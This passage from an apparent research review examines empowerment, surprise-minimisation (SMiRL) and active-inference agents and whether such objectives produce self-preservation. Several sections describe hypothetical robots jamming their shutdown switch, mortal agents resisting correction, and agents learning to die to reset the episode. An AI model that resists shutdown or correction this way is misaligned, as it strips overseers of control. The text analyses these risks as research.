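In another task, a pole hangs from a motor that is too weak to lift it in one movement. The empowerment maximiser swung the pole back and forth until it stood upright and then held it there, almost as efficiently as a controller designed for that goal. Jung and colleagues describe all their tasks as survival-type scenarios, but the motor can start swinging a hanging pole again at any time. Hanging is therefore not equivalent to death, and avoiding death cannot explain why the agent raised the pole.

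Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, give a better explanation. They show that for weak actions, empowerment depends on how sensitively the later state responds to them. When there is only one direction to control, their formula reduces to

$$\mathfrak{E} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1+\rho P),$$

where $P$ is the strength available to the agent and $\rho$ grows with the effect of a small action on the later state. A pole responds most strongly when it stands upright, because gravity then amplifies every push. For a frictionless pole one metre long with its weight at the tip, a small push has about 2.3 times as much effect after half a second as it would if the pole were hanging down.

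The agent therefore seeks the position from which the pole topples most easily. A bicycle is very responsive when upright, which is also the position farthest from a fall on either side, so seeking influence also keeps the agent safe. The corridor example showed that this is not always true.

The hardest machine to control in Jung and colleagues' experiments was a double pendulum driven only at its middle joint, like a gymnast on a high bar with strength only in the hips. It swung upright and stayed there, but they had given it a ready-made balancing action that worked only near the upright position. They also set the horizon and the amount of noise for each task by trial and error. Tiomkin and colleagues later balanced a similar double pendulum using only a limited force at the middle joint, as well as a pole on a moving cart. Their work confirms that agents can discover difficult balancing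 acts using empowerment, though none of these machines could fail permanently, as the bicycle could.

### Rewarding an agent for familiar states

On the side of surprise, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained agents whose only reward came from reaching familiar states. The name is short for "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning". In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. SMiRL works as follows:

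1. The agent begins each episode, such as one run of a game, with an empty record.
2. It observes the state of the world and chooses an action. Its decision rule also takes into account a summary of the record and the number of steps so far.
3. The world moves to a new state $s_t$, and the agent receives the reward
$$r_t = \log p_{t-1}(s_t),$$
where $p_{t-1}$ is a probability distribution fitted to the earlier states of the same episode.
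4. The agent adds the new state to its record and refits the distribution.
5. After a batch of episodes, a standard learning algorithm adjusts the decision rule to favour actions that led to more reward in total.

The reward is the negative of the surprisal. On average, surprisal under a fitted distribution is at least as large as the entropy of the states:

$$\sum_t H(s_t) \;\le\; \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_{t-1}(s_t)\big].$$

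An agent that keeps its total surprisal low therefore keeps its states from varying much. Accepting a surprise now can lower the total if it leads to more familiar states later.

Berseth and colleagues tried this on a small version of Tetris, in which pieces fall onto a board and every completed row disappears. Their distribution gave each square a separate probability of being filled. If a square has been filled in a tenth of the states so far, the player earns −0.11 for finding it empty and −2.30 for finding it filled. The board was four squares wide and ten high, and each piece covered three squares, so the board could hold at most 13 pieces unless the player completed some rows. To keep the board looking the same, a player has to clear blocks about as fast as they arrive.

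After training, SMiRL played almost perfectly. It never lost, matching an agent that was penalized for each loss. Two methods that reward novelty instead of familiarity got worse at the game over time because they kept building new patterns of blocks. Keeping the blocks orderly takes skill, since random play produces nearly as much disorder as an agent that seeks it out. Berseth and colleagues estimated an entropy of 17.1 for random play, 18.6 for one of the novelty seekers and only 5.2 for SMiRL.

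In two scenarios based on the shooting game Doom, SMiRL learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated human body, also trained with SMiRL, learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff, to stay on a pedestal while objects hit it, and to hop forward on a moving treadmill. In these three settings SMiRL reduced the share of episodes with a fall, whereas the novelty seekers learned to fall in many different ways.

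The objective was not always enough by itself. On the treadmill, the body walked well only when Berseth and colleagues added a reward for novelty. In a game where enemies chased the agent through a house, the agent trained with SMiRL alone did not explore enough to reach a room the enemies could not enter. With a bonus for visiting unfamiliar places, it learned to search for the doors, which raised its surprise at first and lowered it afterwards.

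### How SMiRL differs from active inference

The free-energy principle inspired Berseth and colleagues, but a SMiRL agent lacks most of the parts of an active inference agent. It learns from experience which actions lead to familiar states, instead of scoring plans for risk and ambiguity. It also does not maintain beliefs about hidden causes, so there is no gap between free energy and surprisal for perception to close.

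The most important difference for survival is where each agent's probabilities come from. An active inference agent's come from its prior preferences, which researchers often use to encode the task, as Berseth and colleagues point out. A SMiRL agent estimates them from the states it has visited in the current episode. Suppose the lizard described earlier has felt cold on nine of its last ten readings. An active inference lizard whose prior preferences favour the sun will still seek warmth. A SMiRL lizard would assign warmth a surprisal of 3.3 bits and cold only 0.15, so it would tend to stay in the shade.

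A designer can bring the two closer together by adding states to the record before the episode starts. When Berseth and colleagues filled the Tetris record with a checkerboard pattern, the agent tried to build a checkerboard. A record of safe states would work rather like a preference for safety, but its influence would weaken as the agent added its own experience.

### Agents that preferred to lose

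The results in Tetris and Doom depended on changes to the games. At first, SMiRL agents in Doom learned to end the episode as soon as possible, because this brought them back to a similar starting state. To prevent this, Berseth and colleagues trained them in "god mode", which makes the player invulnerable. Early Tetris agents quickly stacked their pieces into a single tower, which ended the game before the board had varied much. Berseth and colleagues therefore changed the rules so that the board cleared after a loss but the episode and the record continued.

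In Tetris the reward at each step is zero or negative, so an agent that ends the episode stops losing reward. The corridor agent had the same reason to die when the penalties stopped at death. Under the new rules, losing the game no longer ended the penalties. The board was emptied and soon began to fill again, so an agent that kept losing would see each square filled at some times and empty at others.

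The Tetris agent's perfect record shows that it avoided losses when a loss led to more disorder. The Doom agents could not die during training. They learned to avoid hits, which make the picture change unpredictably, but their behaviour is not evidence of an aversion to death.

Berseth and colleagues also checked whether episode length explained the results for the simulated body. When they fixed the length, so that a fall no longer ended an episode, SMiRL still reduced falls at the cliff and on the pedestal, but the learning algorithm had difficulty on the treadmill. The cliff and pedestal results are therefore more robust than those from the games, though they still depend on falls being more disorderly than standing.

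Suppose instead that a loss froze the screen while the episode continued. An agent still playing, whose readings vary a little, might average 0.47 bits of surprisal per step, the entropy of a binary reading that takes its less common value one time in ten. The frozen screen would be surprising at first, but its surprisal would fall towards zero as the record filled with identical images. In a long enough episode, an agent that lost early would collect more reward than one that played well to the end. By the same reasoning, a SMiRL robot that recorded a blank reading for every moment it was switched off could collect more reward by switching itself off.

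### The dark room

Critics of the free-energy principle have long raised a similar objection, the dark-room problem. If animals act to avoid surprise, they should find a dark, silent room and stay there, even if they starve. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes a version by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who concludes that because such a life has limited appeal, perception and action must serve some purpose besides reducing surprise.

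Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied in 2012 that surprise always depends on a model. An organism that expects to be fed and active would find it very surprising to sit hungry in the dark. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* formalizes this reply by distinguishing the entropy of an agent's states from its long-run surprise given a particular model. Evolution can build an aversion to dehydration or low blood sugar into that model. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* notes that a bat, unlike a human, might well expect long periods in the dark.

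The reply shows that minimising surprise does not entail seeking a dark room, but its argument depends entirely on the agent expecting food. In the formula for expected free energy given earlier, the ambiguity of a completely dark room is zero, because the agent is certain to see nothing. Only the risk term, which depends on the agent's preferences, can drive it out. Other versions of the formula also reward an agent for gaining information, which gives it a reason to leave as long as it has something to learn outside.

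The psychologists Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone revived the dark-room problem in 2020, unconvinced by the usual reply. That reply lets a theorist attribute to an animal whatever expectation its behaviour seems to require. If people leave dark rooms because they expect to leave them, and monks stay in bare cells because they expect to stay, the expectations merely restate what people do. A defender can answer this objection with independent evidence for an expectation, for instance from how a species evolved. Natural selection then explains why the animal's expectations favour survival, and surprise minimisation explains only how the animal acts on them.

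One answer in the renewed debate was that agents leave the dark room because they are optimistic about finding information and useful things outside. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* objects that an agent that seeks out the dark is optimistic in the same sense, since it expects to reach its characteristic states there. The paper considers the original dark-room problem easy to dismiss, because a model may or may not treat dark rooms as characteristic of the agent.

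None of these replies works for a SMiRL agent, because its model contains only what it has experienced in the current episode. After an hour in a dark room, that experience is almost entirely darkness. SMiRL minimises the entropy of the agent's states as such, which is the reading of surprise that Friston and his colleagues rejected. It therefore shows how an agent behaves when the dark-room objection does apply.

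Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents in two small worlds, one with butterflies that flew about at random and the other an unchanging maze. An agent that minimised surprise learned to catch the butterflies, since each catch removed a source of variation, but stood still in the maze. An agent that maximised surprise found its way through the maze but avoided catching butterflies.

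SMiRL thus produces skilled behaviour where disorder grows unless the agent acts against it. Berseth and colleagues call such worlds unstable and chose their test environments for this property. They expected SMiRL to do poorly on most of the older Atari video games, where the screen varies little unless the player does something. In Berzerk, for example, they estimated an entropy of 180 for random play and 177 for SMiRL, so SMiRL had found hardly any disorder to remove.

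The agent in Hugessen and colleagues' maze could stand still without harm because it did not need to eat. Whether a hungry SMiRL agent would leave a quiet room depends on what it senses. If its state includes its blood sugar, the level will fall below any it has recorded, and the agent may learn to look for food to restore it. An agent whose state includes only what it sees will stay. Even with a blood sugar sensor, an agent that has been starving since the start of the episode may come to treat starvation as normal. Berseth and colleagues note that what the state includes strongly influences behaviour, so adding or removing a sensor can determine whether a SMiRL agent acts to keep itself alive.

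Hugessen and colleagues tried to overcome the problem of quiet worlds with an agent that chooses between minimising and maximising surprise at the start of each episode. It learns which to choose from the feedback

$$f = \left|\frac{H - H_{\text{random}}}{H_{\text{random}}}\right|,$$

where $H$ is the entropy of its states in the last episode and $H_{\text{random}}$ is that of an agent acting at random. In the maze, this agent learned to find the goal about as reliably as one that always maximised surprise. The feedback rewards the agent for making a difference to its world, which brings it closer to empowerment. But it does not distinguish helpful differences from harmful ones. A way of dying that left the world much quieter than random behaviour would also score well.

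### Final failures and disorderly failures

An empowerment maximiser avoids a failure if its actions have no effect for the rest of the horizon, however orderly or chaotic the result may be. A SMiRL agent avoids a failure if it leads to unfamiliar or variable states, however soon it recovers. If life gives an agent some influence and its readings vary moderately, the two objectives have the following effects:

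| What follows the failure | Empowerment maximiser | SMiRL agent |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent stillness | Avoids it | May seek it |
| Permanent disorder beyond the agent's control | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| A quick return to a familiar starting point | May have no reason to avoid it | May seek it |
| A quick return to varied or unfamiliar states | May have no reason to avoid it | Avoids it |

The best evidence that either objective can keep an agent alive without an explicit survival goal comes from the bicycle and forager experiments, where failure led to permanent stillness. Even in those experiments, the foragers lost their aversion to death once they predicted no future that they could influence. The original Doom agents learned to die, which quickly returned them to a familiar start. In Tetris, the agent learned to play under changed rules that returned it to a changing board after a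 loss.

Many threats to a living body cause unfamiliar sensations and then end its ability to influence the world. A fall from a cliff does both, so both objectives would favour avoiding it. Starvation in a quiet room also ends all influence, but the surroundings stay predictable. An empowerment maximiser would look for food if its horizon included both the food and its own death, while a SMiRL agent that could not sense its hunger would stay where it was.

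## Artificial agents built with needs of their own

The SMiRL agent that could not sense its hunger had no reason to eat, and the foragers ate only when a meal kept their options open. A more direct way to get an agent to look after itself is to give it needs. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (Solms, Grimbly and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that uses active inference to meet three separate needs in a virtual world, and that "dies" if it fails. Most of the paper is about the contested question of whether such an agent could have feelings. Solms and colleagues also claim that the agent has something at stake, which bears directly on self-maintenance.

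### How the needs are coded

Solms and colleagues cite a 2025 preprint by Rowan Hodson and others, *Sophisticated learning*, for an early version of the architecture. The preprint introduced an algorithm for agents that actively learn about their world while planning with a model of it. Two further papers from the same team describe how closely related agents work.

*Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026) puts an agent on a six-by-six grid with food and water tiles. The agent's body has levels of food, water and air, which all start at their maximum of 5. Food and water drop by one at every step, and the agent dies if either reaches zero. Air drops while the agent stands on a water tile and recovers elsewhere, but running out of it cannot kill the agent in this version.

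The agent has no direct access to these levels. It receives a noisy reading of each, infers from the readings how urgent each need is, and learns over time what the readings reveal about its body. Its prior preferences favour readings close to 5. At each step it evaluates plans of three moves. The main text describes a score made up of risk and ambiguity, but according to the supplement the reported runs left out the information-seeking part and scored each plan $\pi$ by

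$$\sum_{t}\sum_{i}\sum_{r} q_{i,t}(r\mid\pi)\,\big[-\log \hat p_i(r)\big].$$

Here $t$ runs over the steps of the plan, $i$ over the needs and $r$ over the possible readings. The agent predicts each reading with probability $q$, and $\hat p$ represents its prior preferences. The sum is the total surprisal the agent expects from its readings, measured under those preferences, and the agent favours plans that keep it low.

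Solms and colleagues insist that needs are separate categories that no simple sum can replace. An animal in a burning building that only tried to lower its "total need" might escape the heat and suffocate. Yet the formula does add the needs together, so the shape of the preferences has to keep the agent from neglecting one of them. Suppose each level below 5 is half as probable as the one above it. Readings of 4 for food and 0 for water then have the same total surprisal as readings of 2 for both, although a reading of 0 for water means the agent is dead. If the probabilities fall off more steeply, so that surprisal grows with the square of the shortfall, the first pair has a surprisal of 26 bits and the second 18 (leaving out a constant), and the agent will keep its needs in balance. Solms and colleagues acknowledge that an agent must finally compare its plans on a single scale, but they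 say that their model keeps the needs distinct until then.

According to Solms and colleagues, the agent's guiding hypothesis is that it will survive, and it prioritizes whichever need most increases its confidence in this. In the gridworld agents, the hypothesis amounts to the preference for full readings. Because each agent treats 5 as the reading it should observe, it acts as if it expected to survive.

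### How well the agents survive

The August study tested whether an agent lives longer if it attends to its most urgent need. All the agents had the same total sensory precision. One spread it evenly, so each reading was right 65 per cent of the time. Another concentrated it on the need it believed most urgent, so readings of that need were right 90 per cent of the time and readings of the others were less reliable. Over 11 layouts, the agent that concentrated its precision survived all 60 steps in 41 per cent of trials, compared with 20 per cent for the agent that spread it evenly. An agent that attended to its least urgent need did worse than either. Even a planner that knew exactly how the world worked survived only about 66 per cent of the time.

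No agent survived the layouts in which the farther resource was six steps away, as expected, since a full store of food or water runs out in five. On one layout, an agent that knew how its world worked died when it planned three steps ahead but survived when it planned four. When the agent had to learn how its world worked, it died even with four-step plans. These planning results are only suggestive, because Grimbly and colleagues tested four-step plans in just one short series of trials for each case.

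A second study, *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026), made lack of air lethal too. Drinking now puts the agent under water, where it loses two levels of oxygen per step, so relieving one need endangers another. With fixed preferences and equally reliable readings of each need, the agent lasted 67 of 120 steps on average. Making the reading of the most urgent need more reliable raised the average to about 100 steps.

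The researchers also let the agent's preferences change with its condition, so that water became more desirable as its estimated thirst grew. This change alone raised survival from 56 to 67 per cent of an episode, a difference that could be due to chance. Combined with the sharper readings, it raised survival to 94 per cent. On 72 further layouts, shifting preferences improved survival by roughly 5 to 12 percentage points on average, but not on the difficult layouts where Grimbly and colleagues had predicted a benefit.

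Shifting preferences also kept the most endangered need further from its lethal level. This is close to what Di Paolo meant by adaptivity, because the agent estimates how near it is to a limit and changes course before reaching it. Unlike the glider, these agents can steer away from danger, but they do not produce themselves as the glider did.

### A place that only seems to feed

Solms and colleagues propose giving their agent a place-preference test. Zebrafish that receive a drug such as cocaine in one part of a tank will keep returning there, even though the drug meets no nutritional need. In an informal poll at a 2024 conference on non-human consciousness, the invited experts chose this behaviour as the most compelling evidence that a non-human agent is conscious.

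To create the artificial equivalent, the designers would give the agent signals that used to lead reliably to a preferred state but no longer do. Solms and colleagues predict that the agent would infer an opportunity to relieve some need, prioritize that need whenever it was near the place, and keep going back until the real shortage grew large enough to outweigh the misleading signals. They do not report running this test. They also doubt that passing it would settle much about whether the agent has feelings, since an agent with a faulty sensor could pass and then run out of fuel.

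In both gridworld studies, the agent's preferences apply to its readings rather than its body, so they protect it only as long as the readings track its actual condition. If one tile made the food reading show 5 whatever the true level, an agent that trusted the reading would have no reason to leave, even as it starved. Animals have a similar weakness, as addiction shows, because they evolved to rely on stand-ins such as taste and pain.

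### Is a variable in a program precarious?

Solms and colleagues say their agent has "skin in the game" because a wrong inference about its needs moves it closer to its own end, whereas a language model's false answer has no consequence for the model's survival. They conclude that their agent has goals of its own, which they think most current AI agents lack.

Someone might object that the designers programmed these goals. Solms and colleagues answer a similar objection about feelings by saying that evolution programmed human preferences too, and that any behaviour must have some mechanism. This is a good answer to the view that a goal cannot belong to an agent if something else gave it that goal. But Froese and Ziemke went further in their complaint about robots, asking whether the agent's own organisation depends on what it does.

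In the gridworld, the agent's program does not depend on the simulated food. A rule in the simulator ends the trial when the food level reaches zero, but the computer would run the planner, the learned model and the memory just as well if the level stayed at zero. In terms of the three fragilities, no process in the program would run down because another had stopped sustaining it. The computer needs electricity, but the agent's foraging does not supply it.

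Solms and colleagues place the Markov blanket between the agent's model and everything else, including the agent's body. The body, which can run down, is therefore outside the system, and the part inside has no needs. A brain also has to infer the state of the body around it, but unlike the agent's model, it stops working within minutes if that body fails to supply it with oxygen.

The designers quote the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who grants that robots with physical bodies could have real, non-biological forms of homeostasis, but not autopoiesis. In a footnote, they reply that Friston's 2013 simulation is "experimental proof" that engineers can create autopoiesis too. But that simulation was the particle soup, which made none of its own particles. Even if it had simulated autopoiesis successfully, that would not make a different program autopoietic. Seth's concession was also about robots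 with physical bodies that use energy and can break, and this agent's body is a set of numbers.

### Agents that can die for good

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, propose to make the agent itself depend on its condition. The co-authors include Daniel Polani, one of the inventors of empowerment, and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio. They take two conditions from the philosopher Martin Heidegger: an agent is part of the world it acts in, and unless it does something about it, it drifts towards states that it can never leave. They translate these conditions into the language of reinforcement learning with a few definitions:

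- A terminal state is one from which the agent can reach no other state, whatever it does, and from which nobody resets it. An agent that faces such states is mortal.
- Integrity is the agent's ability to avoid terminal states, given the present condition of its sensors, its motors and its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions.
- Health is the probability that it will keep its integrity over some period.
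- Vulnerability is the extent to which changes to its sensors, motors or policy make a terminal state more likely.

By this definition, someone who has eaten a fatal amount of death cap loses integrity well before their short-term empowerment falls.

The gridworld agents' minds were not vulnerable. Christov-Moore and colleagues list ways to build vulnerability into a simulation. An agent's vision could blur as its energy falls, its joints could wear out, and hunger could reduce the computation available for planning. The environment could even damage the parameters of its policy. Such an agent would have to eat to keep thinking, which brings it much closer to an organism. It would still not make its own parts, unless the designers also let it repair or replace them. And if the damage is only a number in a simulator, the program that does the planning stays intact.

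They then argue that a mortal agent should maximise empowerment over long horizons. Terminal states have zero empowerment, and an agent with many reliable options has many ways to avoid trouble. They claim that, in expectation, greater empowerment goes with greater integrity. The slippery corridor is a counterexample at a short horizon. Its middle square has higher two-step empowerment than the corner but worse health. An agent waiting in the middle has about a 91 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 steps, compared with more than 99.99 per cent in the corner. With a four-step horizon, empowerment also favours the corner, which supports using long horizons.

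But mortality limits the useful length of the horizon. An agent that will wear out within a year whatever it does has no empowerment over two years, so it has no reason to look after itself, like Polani's foragers when they foresaw only starvation. Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest maximising empowerment over several timescales at once. The shorter timescales would still give such an agent a reason to eat, but someone would have to decide how much weight each one gets.

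### From self-care to care for others

The case for building mortal agents rests largely on the other traits that mortality might give them. Christov-Moore and colleagues expect such agents to cope better with unfamiliar situations, because keeping options open for a long time requires a good causal model of the world. They also expect the agents to be cautious about irreversible actions. Their boldest claim is that an agent that cares for itself in this way may come to care for others.

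Other agents can widen or narrow what an agent will be able to do, and agents that share information and resources can often achieve far more together than apart. The first part of the argument is that an agent that plans far enough ahead will therefore find it useful to keep its partners alive and capable. The second part is that if an agent counts as part of itself whatever it can reliably predict and coordinate with, it may come to include a dependable partner, and protecting that partner becomes a form of self-care.

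Looking after a person increases the number of outcomes a robot can bring about only if the person's help adds more than the care takes away. Suppose a robot can bring about eight distinguishable outcomes by itself, which is 3 bits of empowerment. A healthy person's help would double that number, but looking after the person would occupy one of the robot's arms and halve it back to eight, so the robot would gain nothing. If the person's help instead quadrupled the number, the robot would have sixteen outcomes, or 4 bits, after the same halving. If it then acquired a machine that did the person's work equally well, it would no longer have this reason to care for the person.

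Empowering others can also leave an agent worse off. When the foragers' food could no longer support all three of them, one agent survived at another's expense. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that agents may restrict others when they treat empowerment as a fixed quantity to fight over, but reply that in an open-ended world this often backfires because it removes possibilities that cooperation would have preserved. That is plausible where agents need one another, but it gives a powerful agent little reason to care for someone who can offer it nothing.

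The enlarged self also poses a difficulty, because the argument gives an agent reason to value partners whose behaviour it can predict and influence, and people may not want to be predictable or easy to influence. Being part of an agent's self does not guarantee good treatment either. The robot with two arms permanently gave one up when that was the best way to protect its switch.

Christov-Moore and colleagues present a framework for research and report no experiment of their own. They cite work by others, including a simulation in which an agent with a related objective, which also covered a pet's states, gave up some of its own freedom of action to let the pet move about more. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), by Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man, is the most relevant study they cite and reports a similar result. It simulated pairs of agents that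 each had to keep their own bodies in balance. Agents did not help when they could merely observe a partner's condition, but only when the researchers made the partner's needs count in the agent's own drive. Christov-Moore and colleagues read this as support for extending the self to include others. The result also suggests that vulnerability and a clear view of another's suffering are not enough to make an agent help, and that a designer may have to build in concern for others.

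### Where the drive comes from, and what would remove it

The agent that Solms and colleagues describe tries to survive because its prior preferences favour the states in which it survives. If a designer gave every reading the same preference, the agent would have no reason to eat, and if the designer reversed the preferences, it would seek out hunger. None of the published experiments tested either change, but both predictions follow from how the agent scores its plans.

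The exact form of the score also affects whether an agent resists shutdown. The robot in an earlier example preferred to be running with probability 0.7 and off with probability 0.3. Because it aimed to match these preferences, it accepted a 30 per cent chance of shutdown. The August gridworld agents only minimise expected surprisal. For a robot built like them, expected surprisal would be 0.88 bits if it left the switch alone and 0.51 if it jammed the switch, so it would jam it. Dropping one term from the formula is therefore enough to turn a robot that tolerates some shutdowns into one that resists them all, provided resisting has no other drawback for it.

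Restarting an agent after death can give it a reason to die. In the August study, each agent went through 100 trials. After a death it began again with a full body and kept what it had learned. An attentive agent died about 59 times on average, and was hardly mortal by the definition of Christov-Moore and colleagues. It avoided death because it planned using only the falling levels in its body. If its model had included the restart, a hungry and thirsty agent standing next to food might have preferred to starve, because a new trial would fill all its needs and a meal only one. The first Doom agents learned to die for a similar reason.

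An agent with a shorter planning horizon keeps its preferences but may be unable to act on them, because it cannot head for food that is farther away than it plans. *Modeling Sustainable Resource Management using Active Inference* (2024) describes another forager, which has to avoid both starving and exhausting its food. In one example run in a changing environment, an agent that could learn and planned three steps ahead survived all ten steps and always left some food.

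The source of the drive is less clear for the mortal agents of Christov-Moore and colleagues. They write that an embodied agent's fundamental drive is to persist, and that the conditions of embodiment make such a drive necessary. But an agent could be mortal and lack this drive, in which case it would die sooner. Natural selection removes organisms like that. To get a similar result, an engineer would have to select among many agents or give the agent an objective. In the proposal the objective is empowerment, and mortality gives an agent pursuing it something to avoid.

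Giving the agent different preferences would not remove this drive, because empowerment does not include preferences. A short enough planning horizon would remove it, and the possibility of a restart might too. Christov-Moore and colleagues define a terminal state by the agent's own model of the world, so a shutdown counts as death only if the agent believes it cannot be restarted. Most programs are also easy to copy and restore, so a software agent would be mortal only as long as its keepers chose not to use a backup.

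They admit that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction. They reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable agents may accept correction more readily because they share people's priorities. Neither claim has been tested. Their argument about caution also weakens this reply, because an agent that has learned to avoid irreversible changes would have to count its own permanent shutdown among the worst of them.

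### A network, a table and a maze

Other recent papers make stronger claims about self-maintenance on less evidence. *Self-Evidencing Through Hierarchical Gradient Decomposition* (McCulloch, 2025) presents a neural network as a system that keeps itself in existence by minimising free energy. The network learns by comparing its predictions with targets the experimenter supplies, and McCulloch interprets the resulting error as an approximation to free energy. The network does not act to make its predictions come true, and it learned to land a simulated spacecraft by using an ordinary reward.

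McCulloch calls surprise an existential threat to such a system. Yet after the network had learned a second task, its error on the first was 8,745 per cent above its earlier level, and the network kept running. A single learning step then restored nearly all of its earlier performance. The network also keeps a slowly changing record of which groups of connections have been useful, and after McCulloch deleted three quarters of them, it used this record to grow new ones. Its error settled at up to 4.7 times the level before the damage. This rebuilding is closer to self-production than anything in the gridworld agents, but only the network's accuracy depended on it.

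Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, defines an agent as something that sustains itself through a balance of curiosity and empowerment, and claims that self-preservation follows. Kapelko supports this with a table that assigns common instrumental goals to curiosity, empowerment or both. The table assigns self-preservation to both, but Kapelko gives no derivation or experiment to justify this, and concedes that the definition rests on "rather weak formal grounds". Read literally, the formula adds empowerment to a loss that the agent minimises, so with positive weights the agent would try to reduce its own influence. Curiosity is also a doubtful source of self-preservation, because the novelty-seeking agents that Berseth and colleagues trained learned to fall in many different ways.

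Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, measure empowerment in an active inference agent instead of giving it empowerment as a goal. The agent starts at the centre of a T-shaped maze, where one arm holds cheese and the other gives a shock. It can first visit a cue that reveals where the cheese is. At the start, the agent has three actions, but it expects even odds of cheese or shock in either arm, so its one-step empowerment is 1 bit. After it has seen the cue, all three actions have different predictable results, and its empowerment rises to $\log_2 3 \approx 1.585$ bits. The agent cannot leave an arm once it has entered, so its empowerment there is zero.

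Wilson and colleagues conclude that minimising free energy raises an agent's empowerment even when empowerment is not an explicit goal, because information gives the agent more control. This holds for the agent's first move, to the cue, but not for its second. The agent then follows its preference for cheese and ends up trapped with zero empowerment, the value Klyubin and colleagues assign to death. An agent that maximised empowerment would stay at the cue and never eat.

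They also apply this to governing AI, arguing that agents with no empowerment respond only to physical constraints, while highly empowered ones have to be governed from within, by influencing their prior preferences. They did not test any method of governance, and the maze is a weak basis for the argument because the same agent passes through all three levels of empowerment in two moves. The empowerment values also depend on how finely the modeller divides up the observations. Wilson and colleagues point out that in a standard software version of the maze, empowerment is already at its maximum before the agent moves. Prior preferences would still be the right thing to adjust in an agent like the one Solms and colleagues describe, because they encode its drive to survive, but a pure empowerment maximiser has no preferences to adjust.
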